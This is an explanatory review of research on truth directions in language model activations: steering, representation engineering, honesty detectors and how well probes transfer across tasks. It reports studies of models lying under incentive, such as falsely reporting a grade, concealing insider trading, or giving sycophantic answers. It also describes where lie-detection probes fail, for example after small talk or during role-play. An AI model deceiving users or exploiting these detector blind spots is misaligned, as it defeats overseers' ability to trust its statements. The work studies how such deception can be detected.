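Here $z_h$ is the output of head $h$ for one token, a list of 128 numbers. The layer then converts this output back to full size and adds it to the token's activation. $\theta_h$ is the head's truth direction, $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ is a strength the researcher chooses. Heads outside the top $K$ are unchanged. If a head's activations have a standard deviation of 0.2 along the truth direction and $\alpha$ is 15, the shift is $15 \times 0.2 = 3$ units. Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and a strength of 15, and applied the shift at every token the model generated.

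The added term is the same for every input, so it can be stored permanently in the model's weights and adds almost no computation when the model runs. But this means the model is steered just as strongly on questions it would have answered correctly as on those it would have got wrong. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) points out that this can turn correct answers into incorrect ones, and proposes adjusting the strength to each answer.

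The table shows the results when each method could use only 5% of the questions. Few-shot prompting puts example TruthfulQA questions with truthful answers before the question being asked. The first column is the share of answers that were truthful multiplied by the share that were informative.

| LLaMA-7B | Truthful × informative (%) | Truthful (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 |
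| Fine-tuned on truthful answers | 36.1 | 47.1 | 24.2 |
| Steered | 43.5 | 49.1 | 25.9 |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 |
| Few-shot prompting and steering | 51.4 | 53.5 | 32.5 |

Steering added 13 points to the combined score, but putting a few dozen examples in the prompt added 19 without any access to activations. Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA for models that had seen none of its questions, and suspected that few-shot scores would overstate a model's truthfulness outside the benchmark. Scores from a steering vector fitted to the benchmark's own answers may overstate it for the same reason.

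Multiple-choice accuracy (MC1, the last column) barely changed, going from 25.7% to 25.9%. This is puzzling, because if steering helped the model use stored knowledge, true answers should have become more likely relative to false ones. MC1 is a coarse measure, since a true answer can become much more likely and still lose to a single false one. But the results would also fit a change in how the model answers, with the steered model denying or declining more often. Li and colleagues do find that replies of "I have no comment" become more common as the steering strength increases. Dividing the first column by the second puts the informative share at about 97% before steering and 89% after. Even if all the extra uninformative answers were truthful, they would explain less than half of the 17.5-point rise in truthfulness.

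Models tuned to follow instructions gained more, though here Li and colleagues fitted the directions on half of the questions and tested on the other half. The combined score rose from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a tuned version of LLaMA-7B, and from 51.5% to 74.0% for Vicuna, a similar model. Multiple-choice accuracy also rose this time, by about four points for Alpaca and six for Vicuna, but still far less than the scores for written answers.

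Li and colleagues also compared several directions on LLaMA-7B, each at its own best strength and again using half of the questions:

| Direction | Truthful × informative (%) |
|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5 |
| Random | 31.2 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 33.4 |
| Probe weights | 34.8 |
| Difference of means | 42.3 |

Steering in a random direction did almost nothing, so the effect depends on the direction. Li and colleagues had trained probes to tell true from false, but steering along the probes' weights gave little more than a third of the gain from steering along the difference of means. This agrees with Marks and Tegmark's causal tests on their smaller model. However, the difference of means cancels out an unrelated property only if that property is equally common among true and false examples, and in TruthfulQA negation isn't. Part of the vector that steered best may therefore push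 the model towards answering "no". Li and colleagues didn't test for this, and the audit by Namjoo and colleagues came three years later.

Tests on other datasets give the best evidence that the directions capture more than patterns specific to TruthfulQA. With the directions and settings from TruthfulQA unchanged, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Li and colleagues also used TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, to test whether the model gave the true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one written by GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions. Guessing would score 50% on this test, so on Natural Questions the model went from slightly below chance to slightly above it.

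Such averages can hide cases where steering lowers accuracy. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) later steered models to rely more on documents supplied with a question. Accuracy rose when a document held updated information that contradicted what the model had learned, but fell significantly when the document was a distraction.

### Representation engineering

Li and colleagues needed a few hundred labelled examples to find their directions. Zou, Phan and colleagues (*Representation Engineering*, 2023) obtained directions from a handful of texts with almost no labels, by prompting the model to think about the property. To find a direction for the concept of truthfulness, they put a question and answer into a template that asks the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in it and ends with "The amount of truthfulness is". They saved the activation at the last token, just before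 the model would reply. For honesty, which they treat as a behaviour rather than a concept, they ran the same text with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to be dishonest.

They then subtracted the activations in pairs and took the first principal component of the differences, the line along which they vary most. Burns and colleagues had used a very similar shortcut. Finding a principal component starts with subtracting the average, which would remove any effect that the instruction has on every pair, so Zou and colleagues first reversed the sign of every other difference. Suppose that two honest-minus-dishonest differences are (4, 1) and (4, −1), where the 4 comes from the instruction and the second number is noise. Subtracting their average, (4, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the method would return the noise. With the second difference reversed, the pair becomes (4,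 1) and (−4, 1). Subtracting the new average, (0, 1), leaves (4, 0) and (−4, 0), which lie along the line of the instruction's effect. They called the result a reading vector. Like a linear probe, it gives each new activation a score, here for truthfulness or honesty.

"Representation Engineering" compared three ways of picking an answer on TruthfulQA's MC1 task. Standard scoring takes the answer with the highest likelihood. The second method asks the model to rate how true each answer is, using one of seven verbal expressions, and takes the answer with the highest rating. The third takes the answer that scores highest along the truthfulness reading vector. The paper built this vector three times from different sources, including 50 school science questions and five question-answer pairs written by the model itself, and used a few labelled examples to choose the layer and the sign.

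| Llama 2 chat model | Standard scoring (%) | Asking the model (%) | Reading activations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0 to 58.9 |
| 13B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6 to 54.2 |
| 70B | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9 to 69.8 |
| Average | 32.3 | 47.2 | 56.8 to 60.7 |

None of the vectors came from TruthfulQA, so they can't have picked up its style of answer, as a probe trained on it could. This result is therefore better evidence than the 83.3% accuracy of Li and colleagues' best head. Llama 2 models evidently contain information about which answers are true that likelihood scoring doesn't capture.

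### Does the gap show dishonesty?

Zou and colleagues conclude that the standard scores are low largely because models knowingly give answers that depart from their internal concept of truth, and they call such models dishonest. They also suggest that honesty may decline as models grow, since the models' ratings improve with size but their standard scores don't.

The standard score can understate how often a model answers truthfully, because it compares the likelihoods of prewritten answers, and likelihood depends on wording as well as content. Suppose a model, when asked what happens if you break a mirror, would answer with some version of "nothing happens" 60% of the time, spread evenly over six phrasings, and with "seven years of bad luck" 15% of the time in a single phrasing. Each true phrasing has a likelihood of 10%, so the false answer scores higher and the model loses the point, even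 though it would usually answer truthfully.

The ratings are also evidence against concealment, since a model that was hiding its beliefs would be unlikely to reveal them when asked directly. Asking the 70B model to rate answers raised its accuracy from 29.9% to 59.2%, which closes nearly three-quarters of the gap between the standard score and the best score from reading its activations. Reading beat asking by at most about 27 points for the 7B model, 4 for the 13B and 11 for the 70B, and asking did slightly better than one of the vectors on the 13B model. The 7B model may just have been bad at using the seven-step verbal scale.

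Another possible explanation is timing. The reading vector scores an activation taken after the whole answer, while the likelihood builds up word by word. A model could assign a high probability to each word of a familiar saying and represent the sentence as false only once it is complete, much as in Azaria and Mitchell's example about Pluto.

An accuracy of 60% means that the direction agrees with TruthfulQA's answer key on 60% of the questions. On the other 40%, the model may believe the misconception, or the direction may not reflect what it believes, and the score can't distinguish these. Zou and colleagues point out that checking answers against facts cannot separate dishonesty from ignorance, but their own comparison uses the same key. Averages over all the questions can't establish that the model lied. To show that, they would need individual questions on which the model gives the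 false answer while its activations favour the true one, along with some independent reason to think that those activations reflect belief.

Their steering results are more suggestive. Zou and colleagues gave the model instructions to answer truthfully and untruthfully, extracted the difference in activations, and used it to push the model towards the truthful side. MC1 accuracy improved in both models they tried:

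| Method | 7B (%) | 13B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Reading vector, the same for every input | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Contrast vector, recomputed for each input | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| Small trained adjustment to the weights | 42.3 | 47.5 |

Prompting the models to be more truthful hadn't raised the standard score, so the intervention did something that an instruction couldn't. This result is what one would expect if the models had been suppressing what they knew, but the same scores would result if the intervention made the model continue the question in the style of an encyclopedia instead of folklore. The contrasting instructions refer to truth, not to what the model believes. The fixed vector, which is the closest thing here to a truth direction, raised the score by only three to seven points. The contrast vector raised it the most, but required running each input under both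 instructions, which took more than three times the usual computation. The trained adjustment added more than 11 points on both models with almost no extra computation at run time, but it changes the model's weights instead of adding a single direction to its activations.

The claim that honesty declines as models get larger rests on the same reading of the standard score. The decline also hasn't lasted, based on what Lin, Chua and Evans found in newer models.

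### A lie detector that responded to hallucinations

Zou and colleagues also used the honesty vector as a monitor. They extracted it by running the model on true statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, with instructions to be honest or dishonest. In more than 90% of new examples, the vector correctly identified which instruction the model had received. Because the statements were the same under both instructions, the vector can't simply reflect whether they are true, which distinguishes it from a truth direction. Being told to be dishonest is very different from lying without being told to, so they also tested the vector in situations with an incentive to lie.

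Zou and colleagues summed the dishonesty score over the middle 20 layers at each token and displayed it along the model's output. In one example, the model plays a student who got a D− and has thrown away the teacher's gradebook. When asked what grade it would report, the model answered D−. When the prompt added that the student couldn't afford a bad grade, the model answered B+ and described this as a lie, and the detector responded more strongly. The detector also responded to passages where the model was only reasoning about lying, such as whether a grade would be high enough to raise suspicion. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this complicates lie detection, since the detector seems to detect thoughts about lying as well as lies.

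Zou and colleagues present this work as lie and hallucination detection, and report that the indicator identified deliberate falsehoods, hallucinations and misleading statements. This was an early use of one score for two aims. The breadth is useful for catching wrong answers, but it's a warning sign for anyone who wants to know whether a model is lying. A hallucination that the model takes to be true is an honest error, so an honesty detector should find no conflict between what the model believes and what it asserts. Perhaps the model represented its inventions as made up, in which case the detector was right to respond. Or the score may track something broader, such as doubt or a general association with falsehood. The results don't settle which explanation is right, because Zou and colleagues showed examples instead of error rates and left a full evaluation to later work.

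### Reading and steering favour different directions

Li and colleagues found that steering along the direction a probe learns works poorly, and Zou and colleagues found the same for a different concept, how desirable a situation is. Logistic regression gave the most accurate readings but barely changed what the model wrote. These comparisons tested only a few fixed directions and didn't always control for how much steering along each one disturbed the model in general. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) addressed both problems in three recent models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

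They built a continuous range of directions:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the mean activations of true and false answers, $\Sigma_W$ measures how much activations vary within each group, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is small, the formula gives less weight to activation values that vary a lot for other reasons, which makes for a good probe. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches that of $\Delta\mu$. Suppose that true and false answers differ by (2, 2) on average, and that the two values vary independently, with variances of 4 and 1. With $\lambda = 0$, the direction is (2/4, 2/1), or (0.5, 2), which gives more weight to the less noisy second value. With $\lambda = 100$, it is proportional to (2/104, 2/101), which is almost parallel to (1, 1). Giving the second value more weight helps a probe,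 because that value is better evidence of whether an answer is true. But steering along (0.5, 2) mostly changes the second value, while true and false answers differ equally in both on average.

Sadeghi and Becker compared probe directions with the difference of means, using steering strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. They tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA and sentiment with restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp. The best probes classified better, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But the difference of means steered better on TruthfulQA, where the best probe direction moved the margin between the true answer and the strongest false one only 21–64% as far. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means. In 59 of the 60 combinations of ten layers, three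 models and two concepts, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference of means as the best probe was.

A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that the model acts on a direction, and a direction that steers well may be a mediocre detector. The probes' near-perfect scores also come from TruthfulQA answers, so they may partly reflect style. Other researchers found the same gap between detection and steering outside this benchmark. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical failures, cites work on tool-using agents in which a probe reached an AUROC of 0.99 while the model still failed to act on the information. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) documents the reverse, showing that vectors that make a model perform a task can work even where the model's output layer can't decode the relevant information from its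 activations.

In a last experiment, Sadeghi and Becker tested how steering affects wrong answers. They asked the three models 4,000 trivia questions, allowed "I don't know", and sampled several answers to each. They then steered the models towards "unknown", along the difference of means between questions with no correct answer among the samples and questions with at least one. Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points where a model had been wrong and inconsistent, but by only 2 to 5 points where it had mostly repeated the same wrong answer. TruthfulQA would count all these abstentions as truthful. On the few questions where a model's main answer was wrong but a sample had been right, steering corrected between 3% and 11%, and a random push of the same size corrected 6% to 9%. There is no particular reason to expect a vector for "unknown" to retrieve facts, so this doesn't rule out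 that a truth direction could. But it shows how a model can become more truthful by the benchmark's rules while rarely switching to a correct answer that was among its samples.

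## Is there one truth direction or many?

Marks and Tegmark's probes generalized from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary but did worse on statements containing "not". Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that classifiers trained on Azaria and Mitchell's sentences failed on negated versions. Sometimes a probe trained on affirmative statements does worse than chance on negated ones, because it labels the true ones false and the false ones true. A probe that had found a general truth direction should still work when a statement is negated. Either such probes detect something narrower than truth, or a general direction exists but can't be found from affirmative statements alone.

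### A second axis for negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions instead of one. Along the general truth direction, $t_G$, true statements lie at one end and false statements at the other, with or without a "not". Along the polarity direction, $t_P$, the order depends on the wording, so true statements lie at the positive end if they are affirmative and at the negative end if they are negated. The activation for a statement is then roughly

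$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. $\mu$ is the average activation for statements with the same topic and polarity, which the researcher subtracts before fitting the two directions. That leaves four combinations:

| Statement | Truth and polarity | Activation minus the average |
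|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True, affirmative | $t_G + t_P$ |
| Paris is in Australia | False, affirmative | $-t_G - t_P$ |
| Paris is not in Australia | True, negated | $t_G - t_P$ |
| Paris is not in France | False, negated | $-t_G + t_P$ |

A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements points along $t_G + t_P$. Its score for a true negated statement is

$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

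and its score for a false negated statement is the same number with the opposite sign. So the result depends on which of the two directions is longer. If $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 2)$, the probe is (1, 2). It gives true affirmative statements a score of 5 and true negated ones a score of −3, which inverts the verdict on every negated statement. If $t_G = (2, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 1)$, the probe is (2, 1) and the two scores are 5 and 3, so the probe works on both.

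In the table, both sentences that pair Paris with France have $+t_P$, and both that pair Paris with Australia have $-t_P$. In sentences this simple, the polarity direction could therefore represent whether the two places belong together, before the model accounts for the "not".

Training on both affirmative and negated statements solves the problem. In the first example, affirmative statements give the arrow (1, 2) and negated ones give (1, −2). Their average is (1, 0), which is $t_G$, because the polarity parts cancel. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier on this idea and tested it on 52 scenarios in which LLaMA3-8B lied after some preliminary context. According to an online summary of *Truth is Universal*, the classifier was right about 95% of the time, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. *Social Priors* (2026) also fitted the two directions to Qwen3-32B, a newer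 and larger model, and the general one had an AUROC of 1.0 among affirmative statements and among negated ones.

In a discussion below the summary, a reader asked whether $t_G$ might be a mixture of narrower features, some of which could flip on French text, for example, as $t_P$ does on negation. Bürger replied that the team couldn't rule this out because nobody can test every change of setting, but noted that the direction had generalized to new topics, new sentence types and the lying scenarios.

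### The two directions trade places across layers

Bürger and colleagues analysed a single layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at every layer of four small Llama and Gemma models. They used nine tasks, which need more steps to check further down each group:

| Task | What checking it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
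| F0 | One fact | Paris is in France |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | Paris is not in Australia |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| F3 | Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille |
| F4 | Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of the six are in Germany and 1 is in Greece |
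| A1 | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on F0 classified other F0 statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But from layer 4 to layer 10, its AUROC on the negated statements of F1 was close to 0. Reversing its verdicts on those statements would have made them almost perfect, so the probe had found something systematic that wasn't truth. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe classified negated statements well.

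The two directions account for the change. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in activations and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction explained more and the polarity direction was weakening. This fits the formula above, in which a probe trained on affirmative statements inverts when the polarity part is larger and works when the general part is larger.

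Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture reflects a transition in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. This limits Bürger and colleagues' account but strengthens the case for a general direction, which seems to be what remains once the model has finished processing the sentence. It also means researchers can't choose a layer by accuracy on affirmative statements alone, since a probe at layer 7 looks flawless by that measure.

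### When the model has to work out the answer

The layer at which probes can detect truth depends on the task. Probes for F0 to F3 reached nearly perfect scores in the early to middle layers, while those for arithmetic and the longer counting tasks peaked in much later layers. F3 belongs with the simple facts because a model can solve it by checking whether both cities are in the named country, without counting.

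Some probes transferred surprisingly well between tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on single sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 had an average AUROC of 0.96 on F0 to F2, though it had never been trained on a statement about a city. The sums and the city statements seem to share little except being correct or incorrect.

Transfer to harder tasks was poor. A probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of only 0.57 on F4, while a probe trained on F4 reached 0.82. Both tasks require the same facts, so missing geographical knowledge can't explain the gap. When Poulis and colleagues varied the length of the list, even a probe trained on the task itself got worse once the list reached three cities, and adding more cities made little difference. In arithmetic, a probe trained on two-operation sums stayed below 0.65 on three-operation sums.

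These failures have two possible explanations. A model might represent the truth of a computed result along a different direction from the truth of a recalled fact. Or it might not have computed the result by the last token, in which case no probe could detect whether the statement is true. Poulis and colleagues didn't measure how often the models themselves classified these statements correctly, so their data can't fully separate the two explanations. The F4 result favours the first to some extent, since a probe trained on F4 detected information that the F3 probe missed. For A3 the second seems more likely, because with one of the prompts even a probe trained on A3 reached only 0.59.

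They also tested whether the model's instructions matter by comparing bare statements with prompts that began "Is the following correct?" and ended with "Answer:". For the simple facts, the truth directions from the two versions were almost at right angles, while different wordings of the question gave similar directions. With the question but no "Answer:", the directions stayed close to those for bare statements. Replacing the question with random words but keeping "Answer:" moved the directions less than the full prompt did and did not improve transfer. Using both the question and "Answer:" did improve it. In the Llama models, probes trained on two-operation sums, which had transferred weakly to the simple facts, now averaged 0.96 on them. In the Gemma models, the improvement was mainly in probes trained on the counting tasks.

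The activation at "Answer:" may encode the verdict the model is about to output, which takes a similar form whatever the statement was about. That would explain the better transfer, but it could also make a probe placed there less useful for detecting lies, because the probe might track the model's upcoming output rather than what the model represents as true.

### The case for many directions

In these experiments the model reads statements that somebody else wrote. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) instead had models answer questions and labelled each answer correct or incorrect. They trained one linear probe on each of seven datasets, which covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematical word problems. The probes transferred fairly well among three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions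 and SimpleQA), but the biology and mathematics probes worked mostly on their own subjects.

Azizian and colleagues then compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5, but the TriviaQA and Natural Questions directions had a cosine above 0.7. The team also trained sparse probes, which use as few of the activation's numbers as possible, and most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of the numbers they used. *Correctness Is a Direction* (October 2026) found even lower cosines between correctness directions across five models and three tests: ARC-Challenge (science questions), MMLU-Biology and TruthfulQA. Most pairs had cosines below 0.17 in absolute value, and none exceeded 0.31.

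Training on more tasks didn't help much. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six of the datasets and tested it on the seventh, it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh. The best weighted sum of the six directions and a nonlinear classifier also did substantially worse. They conclude that language models probably have several "geometries of truth" that cannot be reconciled.

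Calling these directions "orthogonal" overstates their separation, since the cosine between them can be as high as 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in this 3,584-dimensional activation space would rarely have a cosine above 0.05. The failed transfer to a seventh task is better evidence for multiple truth directions than the angles are.

Azizian and colleagues show that accuracy probes, which predict whether a model's own answer is correct, depend heavily on the task. This is weaker evidence about whether a model has one representation of truth. A direction for what the model represents as true would miss false answers that the model also represents as true, so a probe trained to flag those errors has to rely on something else, such as signs that the model was unsure or that the question was hard. There is no reason for those signs to look the same in algebra and in biology.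 The same caveat applies to other transfer failures among probes trained on a model's own answers.

Other evidence suggests that training on more tasks does help. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* that the variety of training datasets mattered more than the amount of data. Their probes lost about 25 points of accuracy on new tasks when trained on a single dataset but transferred robustly when trained on more than 40, so six datasets may be too few.

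### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues argue that a probe's failure to transfer between domains doesn't show that each domain has its own truth direction. A probe trained on one domain can learn a direction that mixes general features with local ones, and the local ones make it less accurate in other domains. The probe can therefore fail even if a general direction exists, because training didn't isolate it. They propose that models have truth directions at every level of generality, from ones that work in every domain to ones that work in only one, and call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis.

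To test it, they collected true and false claims of five types, along with two datasets about lying. The truth of definitional claims depends on the meaning of their words ("A triangle has three sides"), that of empirical claims on facts about the world, and that of logical claims on inference. Fictional claims are about what happens in a story, such as that Frodo carried the Ring to Mordor, and ethical claims are about whether an action is wrong.

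The sycophancy dataset starts with multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, which the model answers without any context. A user who claims expertise, for instance as a physics professor at Stanford, then asks the same question and names a preferred answer. If the model switches from its original answer to the user's, the response counts as a sycophantic lie. Each lie is paired with an honest case that has the same biography and question, but in which the user prefers the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart just by detecting agreement.

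In the expectation-inverted dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user now expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies.

On Llama 3.3 70B, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes trained on any of the five truth types transferred well to the other four, and a definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical claims. These probes also transferred to some earlier tests of goal-directed deception, such as a model concealing insider trading. But their AUROC was only about 0.55 on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies.

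The transfer among truth types may be partly due to how the claims were made. Another language model wrote the true claims and then turned them into false ones, sometimes by adding "not", so negation is probably more common among the false claims, which would give all the probes a common cue. Negation alone can't explain a score of 0.99, because many of the false claims don't contain it, such as the claim that humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes.

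The two failures also mean different things. In the expectation-inverted dataset, the labels are the opposite of the facts, so a probe that perfectly detected literal truth would score near 0, and one that detected broken expectations would score near 1. The score of 0.55 suggests that the role-play instruction disturbed the representation the probes relied on. A probe trained on this dataset scored 0.28 on the five truth types, worse than chance, as expected if it had partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed.

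Labeling a sycophantic answer a "lie" assumes that the model still believes its first answer, but it might have been persuaded. Ying and colleagues found that the model changed its answer in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it was confident or had been right at first, much as a person open to persuasion would. They got much the same result when they kept only cases where the model was confident and when they kept only cases where its first answer was correct. This makes persuasion less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the model had been persuaded, its new answer would be an honest error, which a probe for belief should not detect.

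### Comparing two probes properly

Ordinary cosines turned out to be a poor guide to transfer in these experiments. They were near zero for most pairs of probes, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. Ying and colleagues replaced them with a version that takes account of how the activations vary:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

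$w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probes' directions, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much each activation value varies and how the values vary together. If $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, the formula gives the ordinary cosine.

If activations consist of two independent numbers with variances of 100 and 1, the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Their weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83. The probes differ only in how they treat the second number, which hardly varies, so they rank most activations in much the same order. Real activations are an extreme case. Llama 3.3 70B's have 8,192 numbers, but nearly all the variation lies along a hundred or so directions, and a probe's components along the thousands of others make almost no difference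 to its output.

Ying and colleagues found that the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation between pairs in how well a probe transferred ($R^2 = 0.98$), while the ordinary cosine accounted for 56%. Azizian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between the ordinary cosine and transfer, which is an $R^2$ of 0.35. A low ordinary cosine between probes is therefore weak evidence for separate truth directions.

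The 0.98 is less surprising than it may seem. A probe's score is the dot product of its direction and the activation, so $w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B$ is the covariance of the two probes' scores, and the full formula is the correlation between those scores on the test data. If a probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect there, any other probe whose scores closely correlate with it has to do well too. Computing this correlation also requires a probe trained on the new domain, so it can't be used to predict a detector's failure there before training one.

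### A shared direction or a sum of separate ones?

Ying and colleagues' main evidence for a fully general direction is that one probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each, including both kinds of lie, as the best probe for that domain. So there is a direction that works in all these domains, at least geometrically.

A single probe that works across several domains may not have found a general representation of truth. Suppose that factual claims lie at (1, 0) if true and (−1, 0) if false, while answers to an insistent user lie at (0, 1) if honest and (0, −1) if sycophantic. A probe along (1, 0) scores every answer to the user as 0, so it can't separate honest answers from sycophantic ones. A probe along (1, 1) classifies everything correctly, but it is only the sum of two unrelated directions. Similarly, Azizian and colleagues found that adding up separately trained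 probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven tasks.

Testing a probe on a domain that was absent from its training data is stricter, because the probe can't have learned a direction specific to that domain. Probes transfer to the five truth types under this test, and a probe trained on arithmetic sums transfers to simple facts. Probes don't transfer to sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies. The evidence supports a shared direction for plain claims that the model can evaluate easily, but the direction that also covers these lies could well be a sum of separate directions.

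Ying and colleagues looked for the rest of their spectrum by training a probe on all domains, deleting its direction from the activations, training another on what was left, and repeating this. The first five directions all worked across domains, and the first had accuracies from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading. After also removing directions shared by groups of domains, they could still find directions that worked well in a single domain and near chance elsewhere. In another experiment, they erased everything a linear probe could use to classify one truth type. Probes retrained on the other types still worked on their own domain but now transferred to only some of the others. A model fitted to these results assigned most weight to directions shared by three to six domains.

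Steering experiments gave a reason to doubt that the model makes much use of the general direction. Ying and colleagues added various directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and measured the ratio of the probability of a correct answer to that of a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. On average, the domain-specific directions raised this ratio by about 5%, and the general direction lowered it by about 7%. The domain-specific directions mainly made wrong answers less likely, whereas the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one. The sycophancy direction lowered the ratio even more than the general one, which may be why a mixture containing it did badly on factual questions. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be combinations that a probe can read but the model doesn't use.

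All of these effects were small, and they were smallest when the model's initial answer was wrong and needed correcting. Steering therefore reinforced the model's initial answers and seldom changed them.

### What chat training changes

Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies better in base models, which have had only pretraining, than in chat models. Their AUROC on sycophancy was 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The directions for sycophancy and for other kinds of truth were also less alike in the chat models. Ying and colleagues propose that this separation might explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models.

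The comparison shows a correlation but doesn't establish that one causes the other. It also relies on probes fitted separately to each model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends testing one fixed direction under every condition before treating differences between refitted probes as a change in the model, because the differences may come from the fitting. In the Qwen models, the directions moved apart only when Ying and colleagues used a stronger penalty on large probe weights, so the fitting method affects the result.

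### What a detector trained on one kind of falsehood can catch

A probe trained on simple affirmative and negated statements, and applied at the middle layers or later, should detect false claims on subjects absent from its training data, including claims in definitions, stories and one-step arithmetic. It does not work when the model has to keep count or carry intermediate results, and it may miss false claims the model makes while flattering a user or playing a role.

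A probe's accuracy also depends on where the falsehood appears in the text. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, put true and false statements into short scripted conversations. Probes trained on bare statements did well when the conversation ended on the falsehood, but very poorly when small talk followed it. Bürger and colleagues' classifier had the same problem. Adding a closing request to check the conversation for lies restored much of the accuracy. A request to count letters also helped, but less, so part of the benefit came from giving every conversation the same ending. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that a truth probe trained on plain statements can perform poorly on chat-formatted text even without the small talk, and adapted the probe to chats before testing it on lies.

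Ying and colleagues recommend training detectors on the most varied data available, but warn that they may still miss a new type of deception. Restricting a probe's inputs may also help. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) had a model adopt harmless and harmful personas and kept only the few directions along which its activations differed most. Probes for deception and sycophancy transferred better between datasets when trained on those directions than on full activations.

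When a probe transfers poorly to a new task, a more cautious threshold makes it accept fewer wrong answers, but also far fewer correct ones. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and aimed to have them accept no more than 30% of the wrong answers on a seventh. With the default threshold, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. Setting the threshold according to how much error rates vary between the training tasks cut the average to 9%, but also cut the share of correct answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

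## Do truth probes read what the model believes?

A probe can classify statements well across many subjects and still measure something other than what the model believes. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) raised this objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, soon after the first truth probes appeared. They tested SAPLMA and contrast-consistent search (CCS), and argued that neither method was likely to find beliefs even if language models have them.

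### Two probes and the word "not"

They rebuilt both methods on LLaMA-30B, a larger version of LLaMA-7B. Their SAPLMA-style classifiers did well on Azaria and Mitchell's sentences, few of which contain a negation. They then negated some of the sentences, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". According to *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a short version of the paper, five of the six classifiers scored below chance on the new sentences, about half of which were true. New classifiers still did poorly after training on the affirmative version of every test sentence and on several hundred labelled negations about another subject.

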